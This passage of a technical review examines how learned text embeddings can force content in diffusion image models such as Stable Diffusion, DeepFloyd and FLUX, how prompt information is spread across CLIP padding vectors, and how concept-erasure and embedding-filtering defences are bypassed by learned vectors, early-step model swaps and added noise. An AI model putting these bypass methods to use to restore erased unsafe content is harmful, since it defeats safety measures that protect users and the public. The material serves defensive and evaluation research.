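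The other possible source is whoever made a shared embedding file. Gal and colleagues promised to release their learned words with their code, and sharing them is easy because each one is a short list of numbers tied to a placeholder. A user who loads someone else's file and types its placeholder gets whatever the embedding produces. The same file can also work in more than one program. Gal and colleagues used their learned words unchanged in a separate image-editing method built on the same model.

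No one can tell from a vector's numbers what image it will produce. Checking its length would not help much either, because harmless learned embeddings can also be 50 or 100 times as long as those of real words. The user would notice a car in place of a cat, but a vector that changed the image only for certain prompts would be harder to spot. Textual inversion files hold vectors that go in before the encoder, so a vector meant for the encoder's output would need modified software. Which kind SAGE's vectors are is unresolved, as noted above, so it is unclear whether they would work in such a file.

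A third party can also interfere without supplying a vector. Some artists add faint patterns to their pictures to stop models from learning from them, and Styborski and colleagues show that these patterns corrupt textual inversion. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the patterns act mainly at low and middle noise levels, where the embedding also learns most. They shift its training away from the object in the picture towards irrelevant areas. The learned word then fails to reproduce the concept, but it doesn't force another concept chosen by the artist. Compressing the pictures, training only at higher noise levels and ignoring the background restored the results to about the level achieved with clean pictures.

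A service that accepts only typed text blocks raw vectors, but this protection is incomplete. Du, Liu and Zhou (2025), in *Misalignment Attack on Text-to-Image Models via Text Embedding Optimization and Inversion*, optimise text embeddings and then convert them into real tokens, producing prompts that the model's images don't match. The conversion may make attacks less likely to succeed, since SAGE's searches succeeded less often with real words, even under a much looser standard.

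### Newer image and video models

SAGE's embedding search covers models released between 2021 and 2023. Its success on DeepFloyd is the best sign that the weakness is not limited to CLIP, because DeepFloyd's T5 encoder is a language model that never trained on images. *Directional Textual Inversion* describes drift in Gemma's embedding space, which makes it plausible that learned words could also dominate prompts in newer systems, but that finding is not a test of whether they do.

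Li and colleagues tested the video models ModelScope, CogVideoX, Open-Sora and HunyuanVideo. Replacing or inserting a single word could substantially weaken the match between the video and the prompt, or reduce the motion. They used real words, which suggests that one token can have a large effect in these models. Their attacks aimed to degrade the video, not to replace its subject with a chosen one.

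Many recent image models, including Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX, use a multimodal diffusion transformer, whose layers update the text vectors along with the image. A vector inserted after the text encoder could therefore still alter the vectors of the other words, which it cannot do in the cross-attention of older models. Whether the vector is inserted before or after the encoder should matter less in these newer models.

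*Prompt Reinjection* (2026) studies how the text vectors change inside such a network. For each token, it measures what fraction of the k most similar tokens at the network's input are still among the k most similar at a deeper layer. This fraction shrinks with depth, and the tokens also become less spread out, which may make fine details of the prompt harder to recover. An overriding vector might fade in the same way, or it might gain influence as the words around it weaken. The paper measures ordinary prompts, so it doesn't show which of these happens.

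## What do these failures show about how the text controls the image?

The vector that turns a cat into a car leaves the CLIP encoder's output for "cat" unchanged, so that output alone cannot determine whether the model draws a cat. Several groups have looked for the other causes by swapping, removing or replacing parts of a text encoding and checking the resulting image.

### Where CLIP puts the meaning of a prompt

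Each position in CLIP's text encoder draws only on earlier ones, so the end-of-sequence vector and the padding after it can gather information from the whole prompt. Yu, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering the Text Embedding in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, explain that the encoder has no padding mask, which would normally keep the padding out of the calculation.

CLIP's training mainly optimises the vector at the end-of-sequence position. Kim and No (2026) point out in *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings* that it does not directly optimise the vectors for words or padding, though the image network uses those too.

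In Stable Diffusion 1.4, the tokenizer pads a prompt by repeating the end-of-sequence token. The encoder processes every copy with the same words before it, so the resulting vectors are nearly identical. The encoded prompt "A photo of a cat" therefore ends with one end-of-sequence vector, which summarizes the prompt, and 70 near-copies of it. Stable Diffusion 2.1 uses a retrained encoder, OpenCLIP, and pads with an exclamation mark. Kim and No found that its padding vectors are clearly separate from the end-of-sequence vector.

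Yi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Working Mechanism of Text-to-Image Diffusion Model*, found that in Stable Diffusion 1.5 the start token receives over 90% of the cross-attention weight on average, so all the other tokens share less than 10%. The start token carries no information about the prompt because it comes before every word.

The remaining tenth of the attention matters because the start vector is the same for every prompt, including the empty one. Guidance amplifies the difference between the estimates with and without the prompt, and the start vector should add little to that difference. A learned vector can therefore override a prompt without getting most of the attention. If the start token gets 92% of the attention at some position and the learned vector gets 5%, the learned vector outweighs the rest of the prompt, which gets at most 3%.

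### Swapping the ends of two prompts

Yi and colleagues took 3,000 pairs of prompts, such as "A blue bird" and "A brown chair". In each pair, they kept the word vectors of one prompt but replaced its end-of-sequence vector and all the padding after it with those of the other. Stable Diffusion 1.5 then generated images from the combined vectors.

They scored each picture against both prompts in three ways. CLIPScore is the CLIP similarity between the picture and the prompt. BLIP-VQA is the probability that a question-answering model assigns to "yes" for questions such as "a blue bird?". MiniGPT-CoT is a multimodal model's rating of the match, given after it describes the picture. They also repeated the swap with only the keys or only the values in cross-attention.

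| Score | Swapped | Match with the prompt that supplied the words | Match with the donor prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | Keys and values | 0.236 | 0.276 |
| CLIPScore | Keys only | 0.313 | 0.188 |
| CLIPScore | Values only | 0.254 | 0.263 |
| BLIP-VQA | Keys and values | 0.333 | 0.444 |
| BLIP-VQA | Keys only | 0.713 | 0.238 |
| BLIP-VQA | Values only | 0.372 | 0.398 |
| MiniGPT-CoT | Keys and values | 0.647 | 0.721 |
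| MiniGPT-CoT | Keys only | 0.803 | 0.622 |
| MiniGPT-CoT | Values only | 0.675 | 0.707 |

With a full swap, the donor prompt scores higher than the other prompt on all three measures. Yi and colleagues conclude that the closing vectors dominate, but the pictures are mixtures of both prompts. The donor prompt's BLIP-VQA score is half the 0.900 that unaltered prompts get with their own pictures. On CLIPScore, an unaltered prompt gets 0.311 and a nearly unrelated one gets about 0.19, judging by the keys-only swap. The donor prompt is about 70% of the way up that range, and the other prompt is about 40%.

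The object usually comes from the prompt that supplied the closing vectors, while a colour or texture can survive from the words. For example, the words of "A brown chair" with the closing vectors of "A blue bird" can give a bird with brown in it. Yi and colleagues' explanation is that the closing vectors quickly fix the outline of a bird. By then the attention for both "brown" and "chair" falls on a bird-shaped region, which can still turn brown but can no longer become a chair.

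Swapping only the keys had little effect. Keys determine how much weight each vector gets, but these weights are small compared with the start token's, whatever the keys are. Values hold the content that enters the picture, and swapping only them gave the donor as much influence as the original prompt, or slightly more.

Closing vectors outnumber word vectors, which explains part of the result. "A blue bird" has three word vectors and 73 closing vectors. When Yi and colleagues repeated the words to fill more positions, the pictures moved back towards the prompt that supplied the words. Repetition both adds word vectors and removes closing ones, so we can't tell from this test which change mattered. Another test, in which they set one group of vectors to zero, showed that either group can convey much of the prompt alone. BLIP-VQA fell from 0.900 to 0.539 without the closing vectors and to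 0.747 without the word vectors.

A learned vector that enters before the encoder can change all the closing vectors, so it may work much like a swap. If so, some of the prompt's attributes should still appear in the image. An easy test would be to include the car-producing vector in "A photo of a black cat" and see whether the result is sometimes a black car.

### The text does most of its work early

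Yi and colleagues also tried using the donor's closing vectors for only the first part of the 50 denoising steps, then switching back to the original ones. Shortening the swap only slightly reduced the match with the donor, until the swap covered almost no steps. Restoring the original vectors did not bring back the original object.

A larger test with 30,000 captions used the whole prompt for the first steps and then only the model's estimate for an empty prompt. The table gives the CLIP similarity between picture and caption, multiplied by 100. PixArt-Alpha is a transformer model that reads T5 text through cross-attention.

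| Steps that used the prompt | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | PixArt-Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 50 | 31.0 | 31.4 | 28.2 |
| First 30 | 30.9 | 31.4 | 25.7 |
| First 20 | 30.5 | 31.1 | 19.6 |
| First 10 | 28.2 | 29.7 | 15.0 |
| None | 16.7 | 16.7 | 14.6 |

In Stable Diffusion 1.5, the first 10 steps provide 80% of what the prompt adds to this score, and the first 20 provide 96%. In PixArt-Alpha, the first 10 steps provide almost nothing and the first 20 only 37%. Part of that gap comes from the sampler. With a different sampler, DPM-Solver, using the prompt for the first 10 of 25 steps gave PixArt-Alpha 92% of the effect. How many steps count as "early" therefore depends on how fast the model and sampler settle the picture's shape.

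Generation recovers coarse shapes before fine detail because added noise hides fine detail first and coarse shapes last. The gap between the two estimates, which guidance amplifies, also shrinks as the picture comes to fit the prompt. The slow waves in the starting noise grow into a layout during the same early steps. The prompt and the noise therefore have competing effects on the layout for a short stretch, and if the cat has no place in it by then, later steps are unlikely to add it.

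CLIP similarity is a coarse measure, though, and the later steps do use the text. When Stable Diffusion 1.5 was given the prompt for only the first 10 steps, its images had an average CLIP similarity of 0.838 to the normal ones, compared with 0.971 when it was given the prompt for the first 20.

### Does the padding matter?

*Padding Tone* (Toker, Galil and colleagues, 2025) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about padding. Toker and colleagues removed information from part of an encoding by replacing that part's vectors with "clean" ones from the encoding of a prompt made only of padding. They tested six models with 500 prompts and 10 starting noises per prompt.

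Four of the models (Stable Diffusion 2, SDXL, Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX) use text encoders that stayed frozen while the image network trained. With clean padding, their pictures matched the prompt as well as before. When only the padding came from the real prompt, the pictures matched it barely better than pictures made from clean padding alone. In the other two models, the text encoder trained together with the image network, and the padding carried content. In one of these, based on the language model LLaMA, the first fifth of the padding alone gave a CLIP score of 0.30, and the next two fifths gave 0.23 and 0.17.

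By contrast, keeping only the end-of-sequence token's vector and replacing everything else gave a CLIP score of 0.30 on SDXL, compared with 0.34 for the full encoding. On Stable Diffusion 2, the scores were 0.31 and 0.33. SafeGuider, a defence covered in the next section, uses this concentration of prompt information in one token. However, these scores overstate the token's role, because a CLIP score compares the picture with CLIP's own end-of-sequence summary of the prompt. It therefore tends to miss whatever such a summary leaves out, such as which of two people is riding the bicycle.

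Kim and No studied memorised pictures, where the text almost completely overrides the noise. They collected 458 prompts for which Stable Diffusion 1.4 reproduces the same training picture from every starting noise they tried. They then altered the encoding and checked whether the model still produced that picture, counting a copy-detection score above 0.5 as a copy.

| Change to the encoding | Copy score | CLIP score |
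|---|---|---|
| End-of-sequence vector set to zero | 0.95 | 0.32 |
| Padding replaced with the end-of-sequence vector | 0.85 | 0.32 |
| Words and end-of-sequence vector replaced with the average padding vector | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| Word vectors set to zero | 0.42 | 0.29 |
| Padding set to zero | 0.07 | 0.29 |

Removing the end-of-sequence vector changes almost nothing because dozens of near-copies remain in the padding, but removing those copies destroys the memorised picture. In one example, swapping only the end-of-sequence vectors between two prompts had no visible effect, while swapping the padding vectors as well changed the picture to match the other prompt. The effect that Yi and colleagues attribute to the end-of-sequence token must therefore come from the whole block of end-of-sequence and padding vectors.

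Kim and No's study and *Padding Tone* measured different things, although Kim and No present their results as contradicting the earlier paper. A copy score drops when the picture changes at all, while a CLIP score drops only when the picture stops fitting the prompt. Setting the padding to zero almost eliminated the copies but lowered the CLIP score only to 0.29, the same score as when the words were removed. On 1,500 ordinary prompts, setting 70% of the padding to zero changed the CLIP score from 0.35 to 0.34, close to what Toker and colleagues would predict.

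Toker and colleagues suggest that a frozen encoder puts little information into the padding because it never learned to use padding for making images. But Stable Diffusion 1.4 also has a frozen encoder, and its padding is informative because it repeats the summary. Kim and No tested this by making Stable Diffusion 1.4 pad with exclamation marks. The copy score fell to 0.14, while the CLIP score stayed at 0.32. So whether padding carries content depends on which token fills it as well as on whether the encoder was frozen.

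The padding token can't be the whole explanation, because SDXL combines an OpenCLIP encoder with the original CLIP encoder, which normally pads with end-of-sequence tokens. Toker and colleagues still found little use of padding in SDXL, so the choice of prompts and scores probably matters too. The replacements also differ. The image network was trained with clean padding but not with rows of zeros, so zeros can do damage beyond removing information. Testing clean padding on Stable Diffusion 1.4, with both kinds of prompt and both scores, would separate these explanations.

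Yu and colleagues take a third position, that the words matter more than the padding. They set vectors to zero in Stable Diffusion 1.4 for the prompt "A photo of dog". The dog still appeared without the four words and the end-of-sequence vector. It disappeared when they also removed the next six padding vectors, but still appeared when they removed positions 40 to 76. These are single examples, and they fit a simpler account in which the dog is stored several times and disappears only when the words and the nearest copies are both removed. Yi and colleagues also found that the first closing vectors matter most.

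Yu and colleagues also propose that words carry content and padding carries style, since they could turn a waterfall into a cartoon by combining the waterfall prompt's words with padding from a style description. This need not conflict with the bird and chair examples, because a style description names no object that could replace the one in the prompt.

### What gets lost in a complicated prompt

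A summary vector is the same size however long the prompt is. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *STEDiff*, found that a single end-of-sequence vector is enough to produce a picture similar to the normal one for "a man riding a bicycle". They then measured how similar the later padding vectors were to the first end-of-sequence vector, both for this prompt and for "a man riding a bicycle and a woman walking a dog". The similarity fell much faster for the longer prompt, and they interpret this as the padding losing part of the context.

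That is plausible, but two vectors can become less similar without either losing information. The attention maps are more direct evidence of a problem. The maps for the man and the woman overlap in the longer prompt, but not when each half of the sentence is used alone.

Their remedy encodes each half separately, strengthens the main components of the result and puts it back into the full prompt. It also adjusts the partly denoised latent during the early steps so that each half keeps its own objects. On a benchmark of prompts with several attributes, the BLIP-VQA score for colour rose from 0.637 for SDXL to 0.701, and for texture from 0.564 to 0.697. But without the early adjustments, the colour score was 0.565, below SDXL's. The gain in colour therefore seems to come mostly from adjusting the latent, so it is weak evidence that lost text information caused the errors.

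### Prompts that people understand and models do not

These experiments show where the information is, but not whether the encoder captured the sentence's meaning. SAGE's search for ordinary English prompts gives some evidence on this. When a model fails on such a prompt, either the encoder has represented the meaning incorrectly or the image network can't generate what the prompt describes.

Stable Diffusion 2.1 nearly always leaves out the cat when given the prompt "A photo of a cat fighting fish", apparently because it interprets the phrase as a kind of fish. Liu and colleagues report that Stable Diffusion 1.5, GLIDE and DeepFloyd don't make this mistake. Like 2.1, Stable Diffusion 1.5 has a CLIP encoder, so the mistake doesn't follow from CLIP's design.

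Other actions are harder to diagnose. The prompt "a cat chasing dogs" fails in 66% of pictures, and "a cat playing with dogs" fails in 29%. The pictures for "chasing" often show an unidentifiable animal running after a dog, which suggests that the image network renders the pose of a running cat poorly. Liu and colleagues add that some scenes, such as a cat teaching a horse to walk, are so rare that both the encoder and the image network may fail on them.

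To separate the two causes, they compared Stable Diffusion 2.1, which uses a CLIP encoder, with DeepFloyd, which uses T5. The table gives average failure rates as judged by people.

| Type of prompt | Typical failure | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | DeepFloyd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific actions | The cat is missing or deformed | 66.3% | 50.1% |
| Noun and verb | "A cat drawing a flower" becomes a drawing of a cat and a flower | 90.4% | 26.5% |
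| Noun and adjective | The adjective applies to the wrong object | 91.5% | 31.4% |
| Subject and object | Two things merge, such as a wine bottle with a cat's head | 78.9% | 42.6% |
| Words with striking associations | One word takes over the picture | 73.3% | 38.6% |

The largest differences are in grammar, which Liu and colleagues attribute to CLIP's training. CLIP learns to pick the right caption for a picture out of a batch. It can usually match a picture to a caption that mentions a cat, a flower and a drawing without using the grammar, because the other captions in the batch describe other things. T5 learned from text alone, with tasks in which word order matters.

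A search selected these prompts because they fail, so the rates don't measure how often ordinary prompts go wrong. The rates may also exaggerate the gap between models, because if the prompts came from searches on Stable Diffusion 2.1, almost any other model would do better on them. When SAGE searched each model separately, people confirmed success for 59.8% of searches on Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 52.1% on DeepFloyd, and the prompts it found failed in 67.5% and 60.4% of pictures, respectively. By these measures, DeepFloyd is only slightly more reliable. The pattern across categories is more convincing than the size of any one gap, because selection alone would not obviously cut grammar failures by 60 points and action failures by only 16.

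DeepFloyd also has a different image network, so the encoder may not explain all of the improvement. Zhang and colleagues list benchmark results that allow a closer comparison. ELLA, which has a language model read the prompts for Stable Diffusion 1.5, raises the BLIP-VQA score from 0.472 to 0.691 for colour and from 0.390 to 0.494 for shape. ELLA involves additional training, but the gain supports the view that many attribute errors begin with the encoder.

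Some failures remain even when the text encoder performs better. In a third of DeepFloyd's pictures for difficult actions, all the objects are present but look strange or distorted. DeepFloyd seems to handle "half of a cat" better than Stable Diffusion, but it often draws a floating cat's face or a cat sticker. Both models have trouble with prompts that specify part of an object or a viewpoint. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, these prompts fail 87.3% and 89.5% of the time, respectively. Adding "looking from below" can produce even more cats facing the camera.

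In *CAHS-Attack*, Xia, Dai and colleagues (2025) argue that Stable Diffusion 1.4 is sensitive to small changes in a prompt because of its CLIP encoder. But they looked only for changes that disturb that encoder, so they could hardly have found another cause.

A better text encoder helps the model follow sentences, but it gives little protection against learned embeddings. SAGE's embedding search succeeded almost as often on DeepFloyd as on Stable Diffusion 2.1, although DeepFloyd's T5 encoder handles grammar much better. A learned vector is not part of any language the encoder has learned, and if the vector enters after the encoder, the encoder's quality makes no difference.

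### Models that process text and image together

In FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3, the text vectors change along with the image. *Padding Tone* shows that FLUX's padding vectors, which contain almost nothing about the prompt when they leave the encoder, pick up information about it during generation. Toker and colleagues generated one image normally and, in parallel, a second that received only the first run's padding vectors, layer by layer. The second image had a CLIP score of 0.22 with the prompt, compared with 0.33 for the normal image and 0.10 with clean padding throughout.

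The image network must have written that information, which seems to be mostly visual, into the padding during denoising. For "a cozy living room with a raccoon napping on the couch", the padding alone gave a cosy style but not the scene. The words alone gave the full CLIP score of 0.33, and the resulting pictures had a CLIP similarity of 0.91 to the normal ones. Toker and colleagues compare the padding to registers, places where a network can store intermediate results. SDXL can't use its padding this way because it uses cross-attention.

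CLIP's end-of-sequence token keeps only part of its special role in the FLUX models. According to *FullFlow* (2026), FLUX.1 takes its main sequence of text vectors from T5 and adds a single CLIP summary vector as global information. A prompt that distorts CLIP's summary could still affect the picture through that vector, but the summary is no longer repeated dozens of times. FLUX.2-klein has no CLIP encoder, and *ImageTTS* (2026) describes the model's text encoder as a frozen Qwen3 language model. Like CLIP's encoder, Qwen3 lets each token draw only on earlier ones, so the last positions can gather information from the whole prompt. However, Qwen3 is trained to predict the next token at each position, so no single position has to summarise the whole prompt for comparison with a picture.

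The early influence of the text should carry over more fully, because noise hides coarse shapes last in these models too. Its timing is uncertain, since even PixArt-Alpha, which still uses cross-attention, needed the prompt for longer than Stable Diffusion did. A joint model would also complicate the test that Yi and colleagues ran, because by the time an experimenter removes the prompt, the image already contains information from the text, and the text vectors contain information from the image. Replacing the text vectors halfway through would therefore also erase whatever the network had stored in them about the image.

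## What stops a learned embedding from forcing content?

A defence can change the model's weights, alter or check the text encoding, restrict what users may enter, or check the finished picture. Which defences help depends on who runs the model. People who run an open model on their own computers can switch off any filter around it, so only changed weights can hinder them, and only if they don't already have the original weights. A company that runs the model for others can use all of these defences, and it needs to guard against raw vectors only if it lets users load embedding files.

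### Erasing a concept from the weights

Concept erasure changes a trained model so that it no longer draws a chosen concept. One early method, ESD (Erased Stable Diffusion), trains the model to do the opposite of guidance. For a prompt c that names the concept, it takes the noise estimates of a frozen copy of the model, with weights θ*, and trains the new weights to output

ε_target = ε_θ*(x_t, t, ∅) − η · [ε_θ*(x_t, t, c) − ε_θ*(x_t, t, ∅)]

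If the frozen copy estimates 0.20 without the prompt and 0.30 with it, and η is 1, the target is 0.10. Training toward this target makes the word "church" move the picture away from churches. The ESD-x variant changes only the cross-attention layers, while ESD-u changes the image network's other layers.

UCE (Unified Concept Editing) calculates new cross-attention weights directly, so that the concept's text vector has the effect of a harmless replacement. A simplified version shows why a learned vector can escape such an edit. Let W be the matrix that turns text vectors into keys or values, k the text vector for "church", and r the output that should replace Wk. The smallest change to W that achieves this is

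W′ = W + (r − Wk) · kᵀ / ‖k‖²

Any other text vector v receives the same correction multiplied by k·v / ‖k‖². If v is as long as k and has a cosine similarity of 0.2 to it, v receives 20% of the correction, and if the two are at right angles, v receives none. The rest of the image network can still draw churches, so a vector that points in another direction may produce one.

Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, distinguish between redirecting the model's guidance and destroying the concept. A redirected model no longer responds to the concept's name but can still draw the concept. If the concept has been destroyed, the model is unlikely to draw it whatever the input. Two of the methods they tested aim more directly at destruction. Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training, which makes pictures of the concept less likely. The task vector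 method trains a copy of the model on the concept, giving weights θ_concept, and then moves the original weights θ the opposite way:

θ_edited = θ − α · (θ_concept − θ)

They set α to 1.75.

To compare methods, Lu and colleagues erased 10 kinds of object, including churches and garbage trucks, and 3 artists' styles from Stable Diffusion 1.4. They then used textual inversion on each resulting model to learn a new token embedding for the erased concept. The table shows how often an image classifier recognised the erased object, averaged over the 10 objects. The UnlearnDiffAtk attack searches for real tokens instead of a free vector. The last column shows how often the classifier recognised unerased concepts.

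| Method | Concept's name | Learned embedding | UnlearnDiffAtk | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 71.2% | 26.8% | 75.0% |
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 65.9% | 21.0% | 71.3% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 58.2% | 7.2% | 71.7% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 31.8% | 16.6% | 70.4% |
| Task vector | 2.2% | 6.2% | 10.3% | 60.4% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 6.3% | 3.7% | 52.8% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 0.6% | 6.5% | 52.2% |

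Every method looks successful when the prompt names the concept. Given a learned embedding, however, the model edited by UCE drew a recognisable object almost as often as the unedited model, which did so 78.0% of the time. A learned embedding succeeds more than ten times as often against UCE as against the task vector method, but a developer who tested only ordinary prompts would see little difference between the two.

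These figures don't prove that the concept survived in the weights. Textual inversion is designed to teach a model things it has no word for, so a learned vector might produce a church by combining towers, pointed windows and stone walls. One could test this by measuring how well textual inversion teaches the model an object that was never in its training data. Either way, someone who wants to block the content has the same problem.

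General damage to the models may account for some of the resistance shown by STEREO and gradient ascent, since both draw even unrelated concepts correctly only about half the time. It can't account for most of it, because their figures of 6.3% and 0.6% are far below 50%.

### Training against learned embeddings

If learned embeddings get past an erasure, one can find them in advance and erase those too. Srivatsan, Shamshad and colleagues (2024), in *STEREO*, treat this as a contest between the weights θ and an embedding v:

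min_θ max_v P(the concept appears in the picture)

The probability is over random starting noises. In the first stage, STEREO erases the concept with a refined form of the reversed guidance above. It then uses textual inversion to find an embedding that makes the edited model draw the concept again. It erases that embedding too, and repeats these steps until it has collected a varied set of embeddings.

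Erasing synonyms is a poor substitute for this search. Srivatsan and colleagues erased a list of synonyms for "church" and could still generate churches with a learned embedding.

The repeated erasing makes the model robust but badly damages its other pictures. STEREO therefore discards the damaged model, keeps the embeddings, and erases the concept once from the original weights. The training target in this second stage builds on a formula that combines several guidance terms:

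ε_target = ε_θ(x_t, t, ∅) + Σ_j η_j · [ε_θ(x_t, t, p_j) − ε_θ(x_t, t, ∅)]

The weight η_j is negative for prompts that contain the concept or one of the collected embeddings, and positive for anchor concepts, which the model should continue to draw normally.

Several other methods also train against attacks, but their search is narrower or needs less compute. *R.A.C.E* (2024) disturbs the text encoding at a single denoising step, which avoids running the whole generation process for every attack. RECE extends UCE by repeatedly calculating which embeddings could bring the concept back and mapping them to harmless concepts. AdvUnlearn trains the text encoder against adversarial prompts and needs additional data to keep ordinary prompts working. Srivatsan and colleagues show examples of learned embeddings defeating all three methods.

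Two later papers support this ranking. *SuMa* (2025) finds that AdvUnlearn and RACE remain vulnerable to learned embeddings, while STEREO withstands them but lowers image quality. It reports similar robustness for its own method, which replaces a narrow concept with a close neighbour, such as a garbage truck with a semi-trailer truck. *Rethinking Robust Adversarial Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025) presents a method that takes only four minutes per concept, but lists learned embeddings among the attacks that still succeed.

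Each of these papers promotes its own method, but Lu and colleagues did not develop STEREO, which makes the 6.3% they measured for it especially useful. However, their test uses textual inversion, the same kind of search that STEREO trains against. The SAGE search uses classifier scores instead of example pictures, so it might find vectors that STEREO's training missed.

### Bringing a concept back without a learned word

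Lu and colleagues also looked for erased concepts in three ways that need no learned embedding. In the first, the original model ran the first 5 or 10 of the 50 denoising steps, and the erased model ran the rest.

| Method | Recognised after 5 original steps | Recognised after 10 original steps |
|---|---|---|
| UCE | 42.7% | 62.1% |
| ESD-x | 37.8% | 54.8% |
| RECE | 36.5% | 45.4% |
| ESD-u | 32.5% | 36.9% |
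| STEREO | 3.2% | 21.2% |
| Task vector | 2.4% | 6.1% |
| Gradient ascent | 1.1% | 3.2% |

The early steps settle the coarse layout, so after 10 steps the outline of a church is probably already there. The erased model then either fills in the detail or turns the outline into something else. With STEREO, the outline became a recognisable object in about a fifth of cases. The outline alone doesn't guarantee this, because the model edited by gradient ascent started from the same kind of half-made pictures and produced the object only 3.2% of the time. STEREO therefore seems to leave the model more able to draw the object than its result against learned embeddings suggests.

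The inpainting test is much less informative. Lu and colleagues covered a square in the middle of a picture of the concept and had the erased model fill it in. The classifier recognised the object in 61.7% to 69.1% of the results, compared with 77.7% for the unedited model. But the square covers only 19% of the picture, and the classifier saw the rest too. The CLIP similarity between the filled square and the concept is a better measure. It was 29.5 for the unedited model, 26.9 for UCE, 24.8 for gradient ascent and 22.7 for STEREO. Some results were still striking. For example, a model from which the task vector method had erased van Gogh's style restored a recognisable *Starry Night*.

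The last test added extra random noise after every denoising step, which lets generation depart further from its usual course. The classifier recognised the object in 30.7% of pictures for ESD-x, 27.7% for ESD-u, 21.9% for UCE, 13.0% for RECE and 1.1% for STEREO. CLIP chose each of these pictures as the best of 24 attempts at a prompt. A model that draws the object in 1% of ordinary attempts has a 21% chance of drawing it at least once in 24. Much of the rise for ESD-u, from 1.0% to 27.7%, could therefore come from the number of attempts rather than the extra noise.

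In a few cases, the added noise brought back a church when both textual inversion and UnlearnDiffAtk had failed with the same model. Passing the hardest test on average is thus no guarantee for a particular picture. (Erased concepts can also return simply because the starting noise changes, a problem for the next section.)

### What erasure does to other prompts

None of the methods that Lu and colleagues compared both resists learned embeddings and leaves other concepts intact. The four that score above 70% on unrelated concepts let a learned embedding force content at least 31.8% of the time. The three that keep this rate below 7% score 60.4% or less on unrelated concepts. STEREO's second stage is meant to protect other concepts, but STEREO scores 52.8% on them, no better than plain gradient ascent.

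In *The Illusion of High Utility in Safety Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Yousaf, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) argue that the usual measurements miss much of the damage done by erasure. Papers on erasure mostly report FID, which is computed without the prompt, and CLIPScore, which is poor at detecting a wrong number of objects or a colour on the wrong object.

They used TIFA instead, a benchmark with 4,081 prompts and 25,829 questions about the resulting pictures. For a prompt about a bird with a yellow beak, one question might be "What colour is the beak?", and a multimodal language model answers it from the picture. They also used four of the GenEval tasks. All the defences in the table aim to stop sexual content on Stable Diffusion 1.4, and the second column shows the average success of four typed-prompt attacks and a set of plain unsafe prompts.

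| Model | Unsafe pictures | CLIPScore | TIFA | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 67.6% | 26.5 | 76.3 | 60.8 |
| SLD | 59.8% | 25.5 | 73.9 | 58.4 |
| RECE | 18.1% | 26.0 | 74.8 | 56.2 |
| STEREO | 2.5% | 24.6 | 69.9 | 46.7 |
| DES | 1.0% | 25.5 | 71.6 | 56.7 |
| AdvUnlearn | 0.4% | 23.9 | 63.1 | 54.2 |
| Yousaf and colleagues' method | 1.2% | 26.4 | 75.4 | 59.8 |

DES, which retrains the text encoder, is their clearest example. Its FID is better than the original model's and its CLIPScore is only one point lower, but its TIFA score on questions about food fell from 84.1 to 71.1. When they calculated CLIPScore separately for each kind of question, it was about 0.30 for every kind, including food.

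CLIPScore does detect some differences, though. Like TIFA, it gives AdvUnlearn and STEREO the lowest scores in the table. Images made without a prompt still score well above zero, so a one-point drop is a larger share of the usable range than it appears.

How much a method harms the model's performance on other prompts also depends on the test. AdvUnlearn does worse than STEREO on TIFA but better on GenEval, where STEREO's success with two objects falls from 34.9% to 17.2%. On single objects, STEREO falls from 98.1% to 88.4%, a much smaller loss than Lu and colleagues found. They erased objects rather than sexual content, and some of their control concepts were narrow, such as the English springer spaniel, so a dog of the wrong breed would count as a failure.

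Yousaf and colleagues trace the damage in retrained text encoders to what they call semantic collapse, in which different prompts end up with encodings that are too close together. They measure how widely the encodings z_i of B harmless prompts spread around their average z̄:

S = (1/B) · Σ_i ‖z_i − z̄‖²

DES reduces the spread to 80% of its original value, and AdvUnlearn reduces it to about 72%. Within DES, the question categories that lose more spread also tend to lose more accuracy (the correlation between remaining spread and accuracy loss is −0.86). A correlation over 11 categories is modest evidence, but the idea was also tested by intervention. Adding a penalty for lost spread to DES raised its TIFA score from 71.6 to 74.5. A penalty that keeps similar prompts similar raised it to 76.0 alone, and the two together gave 75.4 with fewer unsafe pictures. This explanation can't apply to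 STEREO, which retrains the image network and not the text encoder.

The combined method is called SAGE (Structure-Aware Geometric Regularization) and is unrelated to the SAGE that searches for failures. It is less effective on Stable Diffusion 2.1, where an average of 12.2% of the unsafe prompts still succeed. More importantly for learned embeddings, SAGE changes only the text encoder, so a vector that enters after the encoder bypasses the change. Anyone with the model's files could also restore the original encoder.

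### Removing unwanted directions from the text

SAFREE leaves the weights alone and edits the text encoding of each prompt. It takes the text vectors of unwanted words and finds the subspace they span, meaning all the directions one can reach by combining them. If P is the matrix that projects a vector onto this subspace, the edit is

c′ = (I − P) · c

where I is the identity matrix, so c′ is whatever remains of the text vector c outside the subspace. For example, if c is (3, 4) and the unwanted direction is (1, 0), the result is (0, 4).

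The method requires no training, but its protection is limited. Yousaf and colleagues report that it reduced the average success rate of four typed-prompt attacks on Stable Diffusion 1.5 from 78.0% to 44.3%. One of the four, Ring-A-Bell, still succeeded 76.6% of the time.

Part of the weakness comes from blocking many kinds of content at once. *When Safety Collides* (2026) shows that the safety directions for different categories, such as hate and sexual content, often conflict. In its tests, undefended Stable Diffusion 1.5 produced harmful pictures for 67.2% of sexual prompts. SAFREE reduced this rate to 32.6% when it removed only the sexual category, but only to 63.0% when it removed all the categories. Removing only the hate category raised the rate to 72.6%. The conflict was much milder for violent prompts, where the rate fell from 52.8% without a defence to 22.0% with only the matching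 category removed and 26.6% with all of them removed.

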